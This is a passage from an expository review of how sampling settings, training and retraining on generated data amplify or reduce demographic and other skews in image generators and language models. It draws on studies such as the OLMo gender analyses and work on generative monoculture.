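Adding more noise during sampling made the stereotyped colour more common, although Roos and colleagues had expected it to produce rare images more often. On a noise scale that starts at 80, only noise added between about 40 and 5 made a difference. Above that range the sampler may not yet have settled the colour, and below it only details remain. For most of the digits, one can guess the final colour once the noise level has fallen to about 15.

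They suggest that added noise makes samples jump between paths, and that most jumps land on a path to the stereotyped colour because there are more of those. This can't be the whole explanation, because jumps away from the stereotyped colour can cancel out jumps towards it. Suppose that 90 of 100 samples are heading for the stereotyped colour and 10 for another, and the noise reassigns every sample at random, with a 90% chance of the stereotyped colour. On average, nine of the 10 switch to the stereotyped colour and nine of the 90 switch away from it, so the split stays at 90 to 10. In theory, random and deterministic samplers produce the same distribution if the model's predictions are exact and the steps are small enough. If added noise does change the share of the stereotyped colour, errors in the model or the sampler must therefore be favouring one colour.

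Roos and colleagues propose that using fewer, larger steps causes numerical errors early in sampling, which send some samples towards rarer images. But when they used deterministic samplers on the small models, the share barely changed with the number of steps, so numerical error alone evidently had little effect there. In Stable Diffusion, the share of male lawyers rose with the number of steps even under deterministic sampling, so numerical error could still be a cause in the larger model.

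The range for lawyers is too wide to be sampling error. The smallest sample in that series had 673 images, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.9 points for a share of 98.7%. Labelling error is harder to rule out, because images made with few steps can be rougher. Roos and colleagues tested their labeller on real faces with added noise, and the noise had little effect on its gender labels. Their face filter could also have affected the result if it treated men and women differently at different step counts. They didn't estimate the conditional rate for lawyers in the training data, so the result shows that the step count changes the skew, but not whether any setting amplifies the skew in the training data.

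Some of the baselines for the smaller models are uncertain. Roos and colleagues give the skew of BFFHQ as both 95% and 99.5%, while *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) gives 99.5% for the original dataset. The higher figure appears in captions for experiments with a different sampler, so Roos and colleagues may have used two versions of the data. The baseline is also unclear for an experiment with digits, in which the share ranged from 46% to 74% as the number of steps changed. The caption gives a training share of 99.5%, which would make every result de-amplification, but the text describes amplification at high step counts. The share changes with the settings whichever baselines are correct, but the point at which de-amplification becomes amplification depends on the baseline.

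*Diffusing DeBias* is a source for the claim that diffusion models amplify correlations. Ciranni and colleagues trained a diffusion model on Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 bird photographs in which the species matches the background (land or water) 95% of the time. Two people checked the generated images for the matching background, and an automatic captioner described them. The paper reports that the model amplified the correlation but gives no percentage to compare with 95%. Frequent mentions of water in captions for waterbirds would be just as likely if the model had only reproduced the correlation in its data. The paper also varies the guidance weight from 0 to 5, but it reports only the accuracy of a classifier at the end of a longer procedure. That accuracy stayed between about 88% and 91%, and it doesn't measure how many generated birds had the expected background. The Waterbirds experiment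 is therefore weak evidence of amplification and provides no evidence that guidance caused it.

### Which setting shows what the model learned

Stable Diffusion can produce 94.9% or 98.7% men for lawyers, depending on the number of sampling steps. Roos and colleagues argue for using a very large number of steps to measure what the model learned, because the learned distribution is the one that an exact solution of the denoising equations would give. On that view, 98.7% is closer to what the model learned, and short sampling runs understate the skew.

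The argument also requires, at least, that guidance is off. With guidance on, more steps give a more exact solution to equations that no longer describe the learned distribution. Even with many steps, the answer can depend on whether the sampler injects noise. For the digit models, deterministic sampling gave nearly the same share at every step count, while sampling with injected noise gave a share that kept rising. If the two methods settle on the same share, that share is a good estimate of what the model learned. If they don't, the model's predictions at different noise levels are probably inconsistent with each other, and it's better to report a range.

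Image quality is a poor guide to when to stop adding steps. In images of lawyers, a score that predicts human preferences levelled off early, while the share of men kept rising as the number of steps increased. A developer who chose the step count by quality alone could pick any of several settings that produce different shares of women. Roos and colleagues see this as a chance to reduce skew without retraining, though they note that changing the settings doesn't remove it. Most users only see images made with the default settings, so an audit of a product should measure those as well, regardless of what they reveal about the underlying model.

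### Truncation in GANs

Before diffusion models, the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into an image in one pass. They have a setting called truncation, which moves the random numbers towards their average and produces cleaner but less varied images. A level of 1 means no truncation, and at a level of 0 a face generator always produces the same average face.

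*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar et al., 2022) tested the effect of truncation on StyleGAN2-ADA, a face generator. In a sample of 1,000 people from FFHQ, a standard training set, annotators perceived 69% as white, 4% as Black and 27% as other. Without truncation, the generated faces had nearly the same proportions. At a truncation level of 0.5, the share of Black faces fell to 0% and the share of white faces rose.

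They then trained the generator on sets in which 80%, 50% or 20% of the faces were Black and the rest white. The untruncated output again matched the data to within sampling error. Truncation increased the share of whichever group was the majority, so the model trained mostly on Black faces produced a larger share of them than its training data contained. For this part of the study, an automatic classifier with 84% accuracy labelled 10,000 images at each of 11 truncation levels. Its errors could vary with truncation, so the exact shares are less reliable than the trend.

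This case isolates the effect of the sampling setting better than most of the diffusion results do. The model, data and labels stay the same, the output matches the data at the neutral setting, and the skew appears as the setting moves away from neutral. Users also have a clear reason to truncate, since annotators judged the more heavily truncated images to be of higher quality.

Truncation and guidance can have opposite effects on an open attribute, although Zhao and Schwing class both, along with low temperature, as ways of trading variety for quality. Truncation moves the output towards the average of the training data, which makes common values of the attribute more common. Because guidance moves the output away from the unprompted average, values that are common across prompts can become rarer.

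### Temperature in language models

For language models, the corresponding setting is temperature, which raises the odds between two candidate words to the power 1/*t*. If one of the two words has a probability of 75%, its odds are 3. At *t* = 0.7, the odds become 3^(1/0.7), or about 4.8, which is a probability of 83%.

This calculation doesn't use the word's overall rate. At *t* = 0.5, a 75% preference becomes 90% whether the word is rare or common in other contexts, while guidance with *w* = 1 would give anything from 50% to 90% in the cases above. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the more likely word even more likely, whether or not the prompt is what made it likely.

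An attribute can behave differently from a single word because a text can express it in several ways. Suppose stories about an engineer begin with "He" 40% of the time, "She" 30% and "Maria" 30%. The engineer is then a woman in 60% of the stories.

| Temperature | "He" | "She" | "Maria" | Stories about a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 57% |
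| 0.5 | 47% | 26.5% | 26.5% | 53% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature first makes the gender split more even and then reverses it, because the most probable word belongs to the less probable gender. Applying the two-word formula to the share of women would give the wrong direction of change in this example. To measure the effect on gender, a researcher has to generate whole texts at each temperature and count the genders.

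### Running the test

The basic test is to vary the sampling settings over a range while keeping the model, prompts and labelling method fixed. Using the same starting noise at every setting also helps, because it shows which images changed and removes some of the random variation between settings.

For a diffusion model, the sweep should start from a reference run with guidance off, no injected noise and enough steps that the share has stopped changing. The researcher then changes one setting at a time, for example using guidance weights of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and ends with a run at the default settings. The researcher should also test a few combinations of settings, because the effect of one can depend on another. Roos and colleagues would have missed the effect of the step count on their digit models if they had used only deterministic sampling. For a language model, the reference is a temperature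 of 1 with no restriction on which tokens the sampler can choose.

The sweep should include some prompts whose majority attribute is less common under the prompt than in the unprompted output. If every majority attribute were more common under the prompt, a general push by guidance towards the majority would look the same as an exaggeration of the association. Generating images from an empty prompt and labelling the people in them gives the model's own overall rate, which the formula requires. In the earlier engineer example, with 45% women overall and 25% among engineers, the formula predicts about 12% women at *w* = 1. A much lower share would suggest that guidance is acting through another feature, such as hard hats, or that its early pull towards the majority is lowering the share.

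Two further runs can show when the change happens, one with guidance only in the first half of sampling and the other with guidance only in the second half. If Jin and colleagues are right, early guidance should account for most of the change in large features that separate one cluster of images from another. Gender may behave like a large feature for some prompts and a fine detail for others.

The researcher should repeat the earlier labelling checks at every setting, especially the reference one. Images generated without guidance often match the prompt less closely, so more of them may lack a recognisable engineer or a clear face.

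A researcher can also use the results to separate the amplification already present at the reference setting from the amplification added by the default settings. Suppose that women make up 25% of the matching training images, 20% of the output at the reference setting and 10% at the default settings. In log-odds, the total change is −1.10, of which −0.29 was present at the reference setting and −0.81 appeared when the settings changed. The sampling settings therefore account for about three quarters of the amplification. The first part is harder to measure because it depends on the training baseline, which requires matching captions to prompts. The second part requires only the model's outputs at both settings, so a researcher can measure it for any model whose settings are adjustable, even if the training data are secret.

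## Causes in training and in retraining on generated data

A model can fit its training data well and still amplify a correlation if it always gives the most likely answer, as in the earlier example of nurses and doctors. This may help explain the result for cooking images in imSitu, where Taori and Hashimoto report that the share of women was 67% in the data and 84% in a classifier's labels. Most research on how training causes amplification is about classifiers, and only some of it applies to generators.

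### Picking the likeliest answer

If a classifier recognises cooking but can't detect the cook's gender at all, always choosing the most likely label classifies 100% of the cooks as women, while sampling from its estimated probabilities classifies 67% as women.

Partial information gives a result in between. If gender is clear in half of the images, a classifier that always picks the likeliest label will label 67% of the people in that half as women, and everyone in the other half. The total is about 84%, which happens to match the figure for imSitu.

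Classifiers usually give the most likely label because it is more often correct. If 67% of the people are women and gender isn't visible, always answering "woman" is right 67% of the time, while sampling is right only 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the time. A generator doesn't have this reason to avoid sampling, because a picture of a man cooking is as correct a response to "a person cooking" as a picture of a woman cooking. A low temperature brings a language model closer to always giving the most likely answer, but at the neutral temperature it samples.

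Some classifiers behave like samplers even though they always give the most likely label. If a classifier fits every training label, including the unpredictable ones, a new image tends to get the label of the training images it most resembles. If a third of a set of similar training images have the minority label, roughly a third of new images like them will get it too. Taori and Hashimoto use this conjecture, called distributional generalization, to explain why some classifiers amplify very little.

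### When the group is easier to recognise than the content

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran controlled experiments with artificial groups. They took small images of clothes, animals and objects, randomly assigned half of the categories to a positive class and half to a negative one, and trained networks to tell the classes apart. They created the groups by inverting a fraction ½ − ε of the positive images and ½ + ε of the negative ones, like photographic negatives, so ε set the strength of the correlation between group and class. They averaged most results over 20 runs and used Wang and Russakovsky's directional score to measure how the group influenced the predicted class.

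At ε = 0.3, 80% of the normal images are positive, compared with 20% of the inverted ones. A network that used only inversion to classify images would label every normal image positive and every inverted image negative. It would be right 80% of the time and amplify the correlation by 20 percentage points.

Early in training, the networks relied partly on inversion to predict the object, so they did well on images that fitted the correlation and badly on the rest. As they learned to recognise the objects, their accuracy rose and amplification fell, though it increased slightly again near the end of training. Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the network predicted inversion and the objects defined the groups. With the roles swapped, early training weakened the correlation.

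In another experiment, each image blended one picture that determined the class with another that determined the group. The networks weakened the correlation between class and group when the group picture was faint and amplified it when that picture dominated. A model therefore seems most likely to amplify a correlation when the group is easier to recognise than the class.

| What varied | Amplification | Suggested explanation |
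|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the data | Zero without a correlation; generally rose with it until the correlation was nearly complete | A complete correlation can't get any stronger |
| Network capacity | High for small networks, lower in the middle, higher again for large ones | Small networks rely on the easy signal; large ones use it to become more confident |
| Amount of training data | Low with very little data, then higher, then lower again | With very little data, the network doesn't learn the correlation; with a lot, it learns the objects |
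| Overconfidence | Fell as overconfidence rose among small networks; both rose together among large ones | Capacity affects both |

As the networks became deeper and wider, accuracy kept rising while amplification fell and then rose, so accuracy alone didn't determine amplification. Hall and colleagues also varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Accuracy was highest at a weight decay of 0.00019 and amplification was lowest at 0.00052, so tuning only for accuracy would have left some avoidable amplification.

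### A theory of gaps in error

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analyse a simpler model mathematically, but they define amplification differently. They compare how large the model's errors are for two groups:

amplification ratio = error gap with one shared model / error gap with a separate model for each group

A ratio above 1 counts as amplification. For example, if separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.20, and a shared model has errors of 0.12 and 0.27, the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.15, a ratio of 1.5.

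The theory covers ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features while penalising large weights. Each group's features follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the groups can differ in size, feature spread, label noise and true weights. To study model size, Subramonian and colleagues pass the features through a random projection, which works like a simple linear neural network. They derive formulas for the errors when the numbers of examples, features and parameters all grow large in fixed proportions.

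The main prediction is that a shared model can widen the gap even if the groups are the same size and no feature is misleadingly correlated with the label. When there are more features than examples, amplification peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of examples. The theory also predicts that longer training can increase amplification in large models and reduce it in small ones. Simulations with artificial data closely matched the formulas.

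The test on images was narrower. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and trained a network to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They gave wrong labels to 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. In the theory, this label noise adds 0.025*V* to the error of a model trained only on red digits and 0.125*V* to the error of one trained only on green digits, where *V* is the same for both. A shared model should have nearly equal errors on the two colours, because it learns from both sets of labels. The experiment found a smaller gap with the shared model than with separate models. This confirmed a prediction of de-amplification, but the experiment didn't test the prediction that balanced data can produce amplification.

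### What carries over to generators

A gap in error is different from a shift in the output, since a generator could draw men and women equally well and still make only 10% of its engineers women. The theory's definition therefore doesn't apply to open attributes, and its formulas don't predict the share of women. The theory does give a reason to expect the effects of model size and training time to depend on the amount of data.

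Hall and colleagues' mechanism also needs changing to apply to generators, because the prompt specifies what to draw and the generator has no class to recognise. A generator might still learn easy patterns first. For example, it could learn what people look like in general before it learns how engineers differ from them, which would pull its output towards the overall rate. This effect would be drift rather than exaggeration, and the classifier experiments don't test it.

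The direct evidence on generators is mixed and doesn't support a general rule that larger ones amplify bias more. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) describes diffusion models trained without prompts on images of digits, 90% of them sixes and 10% nines. A model with two encoding blocks roughly reproduced these proportions, while models with three to six blocks tended to produce too many sixes. The paper attributes this to the more abstract features in deeper networks, but also considers excess parameters as an explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with faces, however, the small diffusion model shifted attributes more than the large one. They measured shifts in either direction, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other.

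A generator can also favour its training examples before it memorises any of them. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained pairs of models on separate sets of 1,024 celebrity photographs and generated images from the same starting noise. The two models' outputs at first became more alike, then grew apart and moved closer to each model's own training photographs while the loss on unseen photographs was still falling. Fewer than one output in 1,000 replicated a training image by the usual test for near-copies.

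The "bias" in that title means closeness to the training examples, not skew. It could shift the share of women from that in the training data only if the model favoured some kinds of example over others, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues didn't measure attributes. But their result means a developer can't assume a model is a fair sampler just because its loss on new data is still improving.

*Position* (2026) calls for more study of training dynamics and lists as an open problem what share of women a developer should put in the training data to get a chosen share in the output. If a generator always halved the odds of a woman, a developer who wanted 25% women in the output would need 40% in the training data, because the odds would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. No published study establishes such a constant for the whole process from training data to finished model.

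### How a small change compounds

If developers train each new model on the previous model's output, even slight amplification can build up. Suppose women make up 25% of the engineers in the original data, which is odds of 0.333, and each model multiplies those odds by 0.9. The first model's output then has odds of 0.3, or 23% women. If the second model trains only on that output, its odds are 0.27, or 21%. After *n* models, the odds are 0.333 × 0.9^*n*.

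The table also shows what happens if each training set includes some fresh human data with 25% women.

| Model | Generated data only | 80% generated, 20% human | 50% generated, 50% human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 5th | 16% | 19% | 21% |
| 10th | 10% | 18% | 21% |
| 20th | 4% | 17% | 21% |

The first model trains only on human data in every column. The share of women then falls towards zero unless training includes fresh data, in which case it settles at a level that depends on the mixture.

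Temperature can make the change accelerate because it multiplies the log-odds, which has a larger effect when the skew is larger. A temperature of 0.9 applied to a choice between two words would take 25% to about 4% after ten rounds, rather than 10%. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, which uses a temperature of 0.9 to generate biographies with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and then continues the model's pretraining on generated text.

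### When retraining stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto derive a limit on how much the bias can grow. In each round of their setup, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels *k* more. A new model then trains on all the data collected so far. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if the average bias of the model's output is always within δ of the bias in its training data.

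Suppose that the training data have drifted by *B* from the human rate. The next model's labels can then be off by as much as *B* + δ. Human labels add no drift, so the average drift in the new data is at most *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (*B* + δ). The drift stops growing when this equals *B*, which happens at *B* = *k*δ/*m*. Adding the model's own error of δ gives

largest total change in bias = δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

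The limit is 2δ if the model labels half of the new examples, and 5δ if it labels 80% of them. Without new human labels, there is no limit. The result also requires that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this in three settings. In one, where half of the small images in the dataset showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over about 90 rounds, even when the model labelled 80% of the new data. Although the classifiers always chose the most likely label, they behaved much like samplers, as distributional generalization predicts.

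The imSitu classifier was far less stable. In activities where most people were women, they made up 70% of the data but 90% of the first model's predictions. A δ of 20 points gives a limit of at least 40 points, which is more than the 30 points between 70% and 100%. After 16 rounds, women made up 97% of predictions when the model labelled 80% of the new data, and 95% when it labelled half. Over the same rounds, the predicted share of men rose in activities where most people were men.

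For text, they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences, and the model wrote 80% of the new completions. They compared nucleus sampling, which draws from the most probable words, with beam search, which searches for the most probable whole text. The average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling. The human text averaged 0.1.

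Toxic completions, by contrast, fell from 23% of the human text to 14.5% of the first model's output. With sampling, the share was still 14.5% at the end, so the large initial change didn't compound. A first-round gap therefore doesn't establish the constant multiplier in the table above, which is an assumption to test.

Overfitting the GPT-2 model reduced the final number of quotation marks under beam search from 5.7 to 0.8. It also made the text less coherent and raised the memorisation rate from 11% to 25%.

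The limit applies to the average over many runs, so even a faithful sampler can lose a rare attribute by chance. If 2% of the images for a prompt have the attribute and the next model trains on 100 generated images, there is a 13% chance that none of those images has it. A later model can't recover the attribute from those images alone. Wyllie et al. (2024) report that chains of generative models eventually converge to the majority.

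### Training other models on generated images

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested a single round of this process. They replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the images in two captioned datasets with images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then trained OpenCLIP (an open version of the image-text model CLIP) and two captioning models, and measured differences between groups.

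The results showed no consistent amplification. As generated images replaced real ones in the training data, OpenCLIP's gap in image retrieval between age groups widened, while its gap between men and women narrowed. Half of the OpenCLIP results showed no clear trend. For one captioning model, the leakage score for skin tone rose from 1.1 to 3.1. For the other, it was 2.2 with either all real or all generated images.

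The gap in retrieval accuracy between images of men and images of women can shrink because the model gets worse at retrieving both. The supplement to *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* reports how often the correct image was among the top five search results. With real training images, the rate was 6.9% for images of men and 5.7% for images of women. With only generated images, it fell to 5.1% for both.

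Chen and colleagues suggest that blurred faces in the generated images may have hidden gender and age, and that the original datasets may already have had similar biases. Another likely reason is that they used the datasets' own captions as prompts. Seshadri and colleagues had found very little amplification when they prompted Stable Diffusion with captions from its training data. Short prompts from real users could add more skew.

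*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) followed image classifiers over several generations and also got mixed results. The change in bias depended on the dataset, the classifier's architecture and the quality of the generator.

### Loops of images and captions

Outputs can also drift without retraining. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had Stable Diffusion XL generate an image, had another model describe it, and used the description as the next prompt. They ran 700 loops of 100 steps each, from 100 varied prompts at seven captioning temperatures. The loops ended in 12 groups of similar scenes, such as stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and grand interiors.

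The number 12 is somewhat arbitrary, because the clustering method divides any collection into groups and found more groups when applied to some temperatures separately. The recurring scenes are better evidence of convergence. In a second experiment with four image generators and four captioning models, the choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much descriptions changed between steps, while the choice of generator explained only 0.2%. A loop can therefore drift mainly because of what the captions leave out.

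Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, studied who appears in generated images. They captioned real photographs and generated a new image from each caption, usually only once. The captions rarely mentioned gender, age or ethnicity, so the generator had to supply them.

The share of women rose from 23% to 66% in photographs of dance and music, from 9% to 20% in sports, and from 59% to 92% among happy faces in one dataset. By the definitions used here, only the happy faces became more skewed in the original direction. Sports became more balanced, and in dance and music the majority changed from men to women.

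These results are consistent with a loop in which captions omit the original gender and the generator fills in its own default. Repeating the loop need not multiply the skew each time, because each new caption can omit gender again. Some of the smaller changes may be due to differences in labelling, since the original labels came with the datasets while a vision-language model labelled the generated images.

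Retraining could still add to the drift. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (2025) finds that when text and image models train on each other's output, the feedback can speed up the loss of variety unless something outside the loop counteracts it. To separate the two effects, a researcher could run the same caption loop twice, once with fixed models and once with retraining after every round, and count how often the attribute appears at each step.

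## Comparing language model output with its training text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes both its OLMo language models and their training text, so researchers can compare the models' output with that text. Dolma, the corpus used to train the first version, contains about three trillion tokens. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) found in *How Far Can Bias Go?* that, in a sample of Dolma, only 28 of 220 occupations appear more often with female words than with male ones. The average share of women was about 8.5 percentage points lower in the model trained on Dolma than in the corpus, and about 27 points higher in a version tuned to act as an assistant. Whether either change counts as amplification depends partly on how researchers derive a baseline from the corpus.

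### Counting gendered words

In text, researchers usually count the gendered words in sentences that name an occupation. This can link a word to the wrong person, as with the Wikipedia baseline for BERT.

Many sentences contain no gendered word, and they aren't a random sample. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, counted how often adjectives such as "male" and "female" modify 37 occupation names in Reddit threads and Wikipedia. If writers mentioned gender because it was unusual, as they would a banana's blue colour, they would mention it most for occupations dominated by one sex. But mentions of gender correlated only weakly with how lopsided an occupation was (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia). Reddit users mentioned either gender more often for occupations with more women, with a correlation of 0.49.

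Reporting bias in text may therefore differ from that in image captions, where writers mentioned a woman's gender more often in occupations with few women. It probably affects pronouns less, because English writers can hardly avoid them when describing one person at length, but Ju and colleagues didn't study pronouns.

Even a perfect count of who appears near the word "engineer" would include contexts that the prompt excludes. For the prompt "On a typical day, the engineer", the conditional rate is the share of passages beginning with those words in which the engineer is a woman. Researchers can search an open corpus for such passages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used a related tool, OLMoTrace, to match phrases in the output of OLMo 2 to documents in its training data. Searching for the prompts instead would be the text equivalent of matching captions to prompts, which removed much of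 the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion. Neither of the two OLMo studies of gender described below searched the training data for its prompts.

### OLMo 7B and the Dolma corpus

Thaler and colleagues retrieved 100,000 documents for each occupation and looked for words such as "he", "she" and "father" in the sentences that named it. Some occupation names, such as "model" and "principal", have other meanings. Searches for others, such as "actor" and "waiter", miss women described as actresses or waitresses.

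They generated the output from 23 prompts, of which 13 were neutral, five praised the worker and five criticised them. With four decoding settings and 50 responses to each combination, this produced just over a million texts per model, or more than three million in all. They kept a response only if all its gendered words were of the same gender.

The tests covered the base version of OLMo 7B and two tuned versions. The first was tuned with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. The second, called Instruct, was the SFT version after further training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one.

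| | Average distance from an even split | Change in women's average share from the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 25 points | – |
| Base model | 35 points | −8.5 points |
| After SFT | 21 points | +10.5 points |
| Instruct | 25 points | +27.1 points |

The last column is the study's amplification score, which is women's share in the output minus their share in the corpus, so it is positive whenever women become more common. Under this rule, the base model's −8.5 counts as "de-amplification". But if an occupation is 20% women in the corpus and 10% in the output, men's lead over an even split has grown from 30 points to 40, which is amplification in the usual sense. A fall in women's share is de-amplification only in the 28 occupations where women were the majority. Thaler and colleagues do say elsewhere that the base model amplifies gender bias, and the middle column supports this.

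The middle column can mislead too. Instruct's output is as far from an even split as the corpus is, so a score based only on the size of the skew would show no change, even though women's average share rose by 27 points. In the life, physical and social sciences, the skew reversed, with women's share rising from roughly a quarter to more than three quarters.

The 8.5 points may overstate how much the base model's output differs from its training data, because the corpus figure is a share of word matches within sentences and the output figure is a share of whole texts. If 25% of the gendered words were female in both the corpus and the output, and each response contained two such words chosen independently, both words would be female in 6.25% of responses and male in 56.25%. Women would then make up 10% of the responses that pass the filter, so a model that reproduced the word counts exactly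 would appear to have lowered women's share by 15 points. The distortion is probably much smaller in practice, because most gendered words in a short profile refer to the same person. Applying the same filter to passages from the corpus would measure it.

Decoding settings and prompt type explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, because most of the variation is between occupations. If women's share has a standard deviation of 20 points across occupations and half of the settings lower every share by 5 points, the settings will explain only about 1.5% of the variation.

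The base and tuned models also received different prompts. The base model continued fragments such as "On a typical day, the nurse", while the tuned models answered requests to describe a specific person who is a nurse. Some of the difference between the models could come from the wording of the prompts.

The tuning data probably also explain part of it. In the SFT examples, 39% of the gendered associations with occupations were female. Women's average share in the Dolma sample must have been at least 25%, since a lower share would put the occupations more than 25 points from an even split on average. Adding 10.5 points gives at least 35% for the SFT model, which is close to 39%. The same calculation gives at least 52% for Instruct, so the preference stage raised the female share above that in the SFT data.

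DPO could have this effect even if its preferred answers lean male, because it trains on the difference between preferred and rejected answers. In the preference data for Instruct, the average gender imbalance was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Training the model away from the rejected answers therefore shifts its output towards women, and the comparison sets no target share at which the shift should stop. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers had this effect, but they didn't retrain the model to test it.

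### OLMo 3 at four stages of training

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, from the base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. They asked each version for stories about a person, stating only the person's occupation and whether they had attended university. They used 15 occupations and four temperatures, and collected 20 stories for each combination of model version, occupation, university attendance and temperature, for a total of 9,600.

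Another language model labelled each main character's gender. The researchers tested it on a separate set of stories whose prompts stated the gender, and its labels matched the prompts 90.5% of the time. In that set, 15.9% of the stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns, so counting pronouns would have missed them.

The table shows the odds of a female character relative to the base model. The last column applies the odds ratio to an occupation with 25% women in the base model's stories.

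| Stage | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Share of women, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 44% |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 48% |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 51% |

SFT accounts for nearly three quarters of the total change in log-odds. The two later increases are less certain than the first because the intervals overlap so much. The occupations also stayed far apart. The odds of a woman were 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist, and 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist. Post-training (SFT and the stages after it) thus added a general lean towards women without removing the stereotypes. But the regression assumes the same multiplier for every occupation, so it can't show whether some shifted more than others.

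For nearly all of the 84 occupations from which the 15 came, even the base model made more characters women than US labour figures would suggest. The older OLMo base model had leaned towards men. The newer training data could explain this, but so could the prompt, which asked the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. That wording might encourage less conventional characters.

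Gadhia and colleagues searched the SFT data for the cause of the later shift. Female words outnumber male ones in that data by 7.7%, or 0.07 in log-odds, while the shift after SFT is 0.84. Mentions of the 15 occupations are mostly male, which should push the model the other way. The researchers conclude that neither the surplus of female words nor the occupation mentions explain the change.

That conclusion is fair for those two figures, but it doesn't rule out the SFT data as the cause. The 7.7% is an overall rate that includes every mother and queen in the data. The conditional rate is the share of women among responses that invent a character. The occupation figures come from the users' messages, whereas fine-tuning normally teaches a model to imitate the responses. If other chatbots wrote a few thousand of the stories and usually chose heroines, the model could have learned to do the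 same even though the stories barely affected the word totals.

Whatever its cause, the shift doesn't amplify the male skew in the occupation mentions. It reduces that skew up to an even split and reverses it beyond that point. Gadhia and colleagues compared the base model with labour statistics instead of its pretraining text, so it is unknown whether the base model had amplified any skew in that text.

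### From one attribute to variety

A model can also become narrower in ways that a count of women and men would miss. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, give a general definition. They choose a function *h* that extracts an attribute from a text, such as its sentiment, and a measure of spread, such as entropy. Generative monoculture occurs when

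spread of *h* in the model's output < spread of *h* in the source data

The definition of monoculture doesn't specify a direction. If 30% of human reviews of a book are positive and all of the model's are, the output is narrower but the skew has reversed, so this is monoculture without amplification. For an attribute with two values, amplification always produces monoculture.

For their first test, they took ten Goodreads reviews of each of 742 books and had language models write up to ten more per book. A classifier marked each review as positive or negative. They calculated the share of books whose average score was above 0.95, which with ten reviews means every one was positive. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a single review is positive, assuming ten independent reviews and the same chance for every book.

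| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews | Implied chance of a positive review |
|---|---|---|
| Goodreads | 2.8% | 70% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% | 75% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 after SFT) | 44.7% | 92% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 82.1% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% | Close to 100% |

Books differ in how much people like them, so the last column is only a rough guide. It suggests that the base model stayed fairly close to the human reviews and that the tuned models didn't. Wu and colleagues attribute the largest loss of variety to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Llama 2 Chat had undergone and Vicuna hadn't. But the two models also learned from different examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

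The baseline is uncertain too. Goodreads was probably in the training data, though Wu and colleagues couldn't confirm it, and the models must have seen other writing about books. A prompt for a "personalized review" might be closer to some of that writing than to a long Goodreads post.

Changing the sampling settings didn't close the gap. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person lowered the share of books with only positive reviews from 82.1% to 58.1% at a temperature of 1.2. At a temperature of 1.5 with no limit on the choice of tokens, only about half of its reviews passed a basic fluency check, even without a persona.

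The second task shows that narrowing can be useful. Wu and colleagues compared correct human solutions to 100 easy programming problems with correct solutions from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models' solutions were much more alike, and a plagiarism detector gave them very high scores but scored the human solutions at zero. However, the models' attempts were more than twice as likely to be correct as the human ones, and the models' programs generally ran faster.

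A measure of spread doesn't identify which ideas have disappeared. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) measured which ideas about climate change became more or less common after tuning. They wrote 64 versions of a question about the best or most promising response to climate change and collected 50 answers to each from base and tuned models in eight families. They then sorted keywords from the answers into 48 topics and estimated how tuning changed the odds of mentioning each one.

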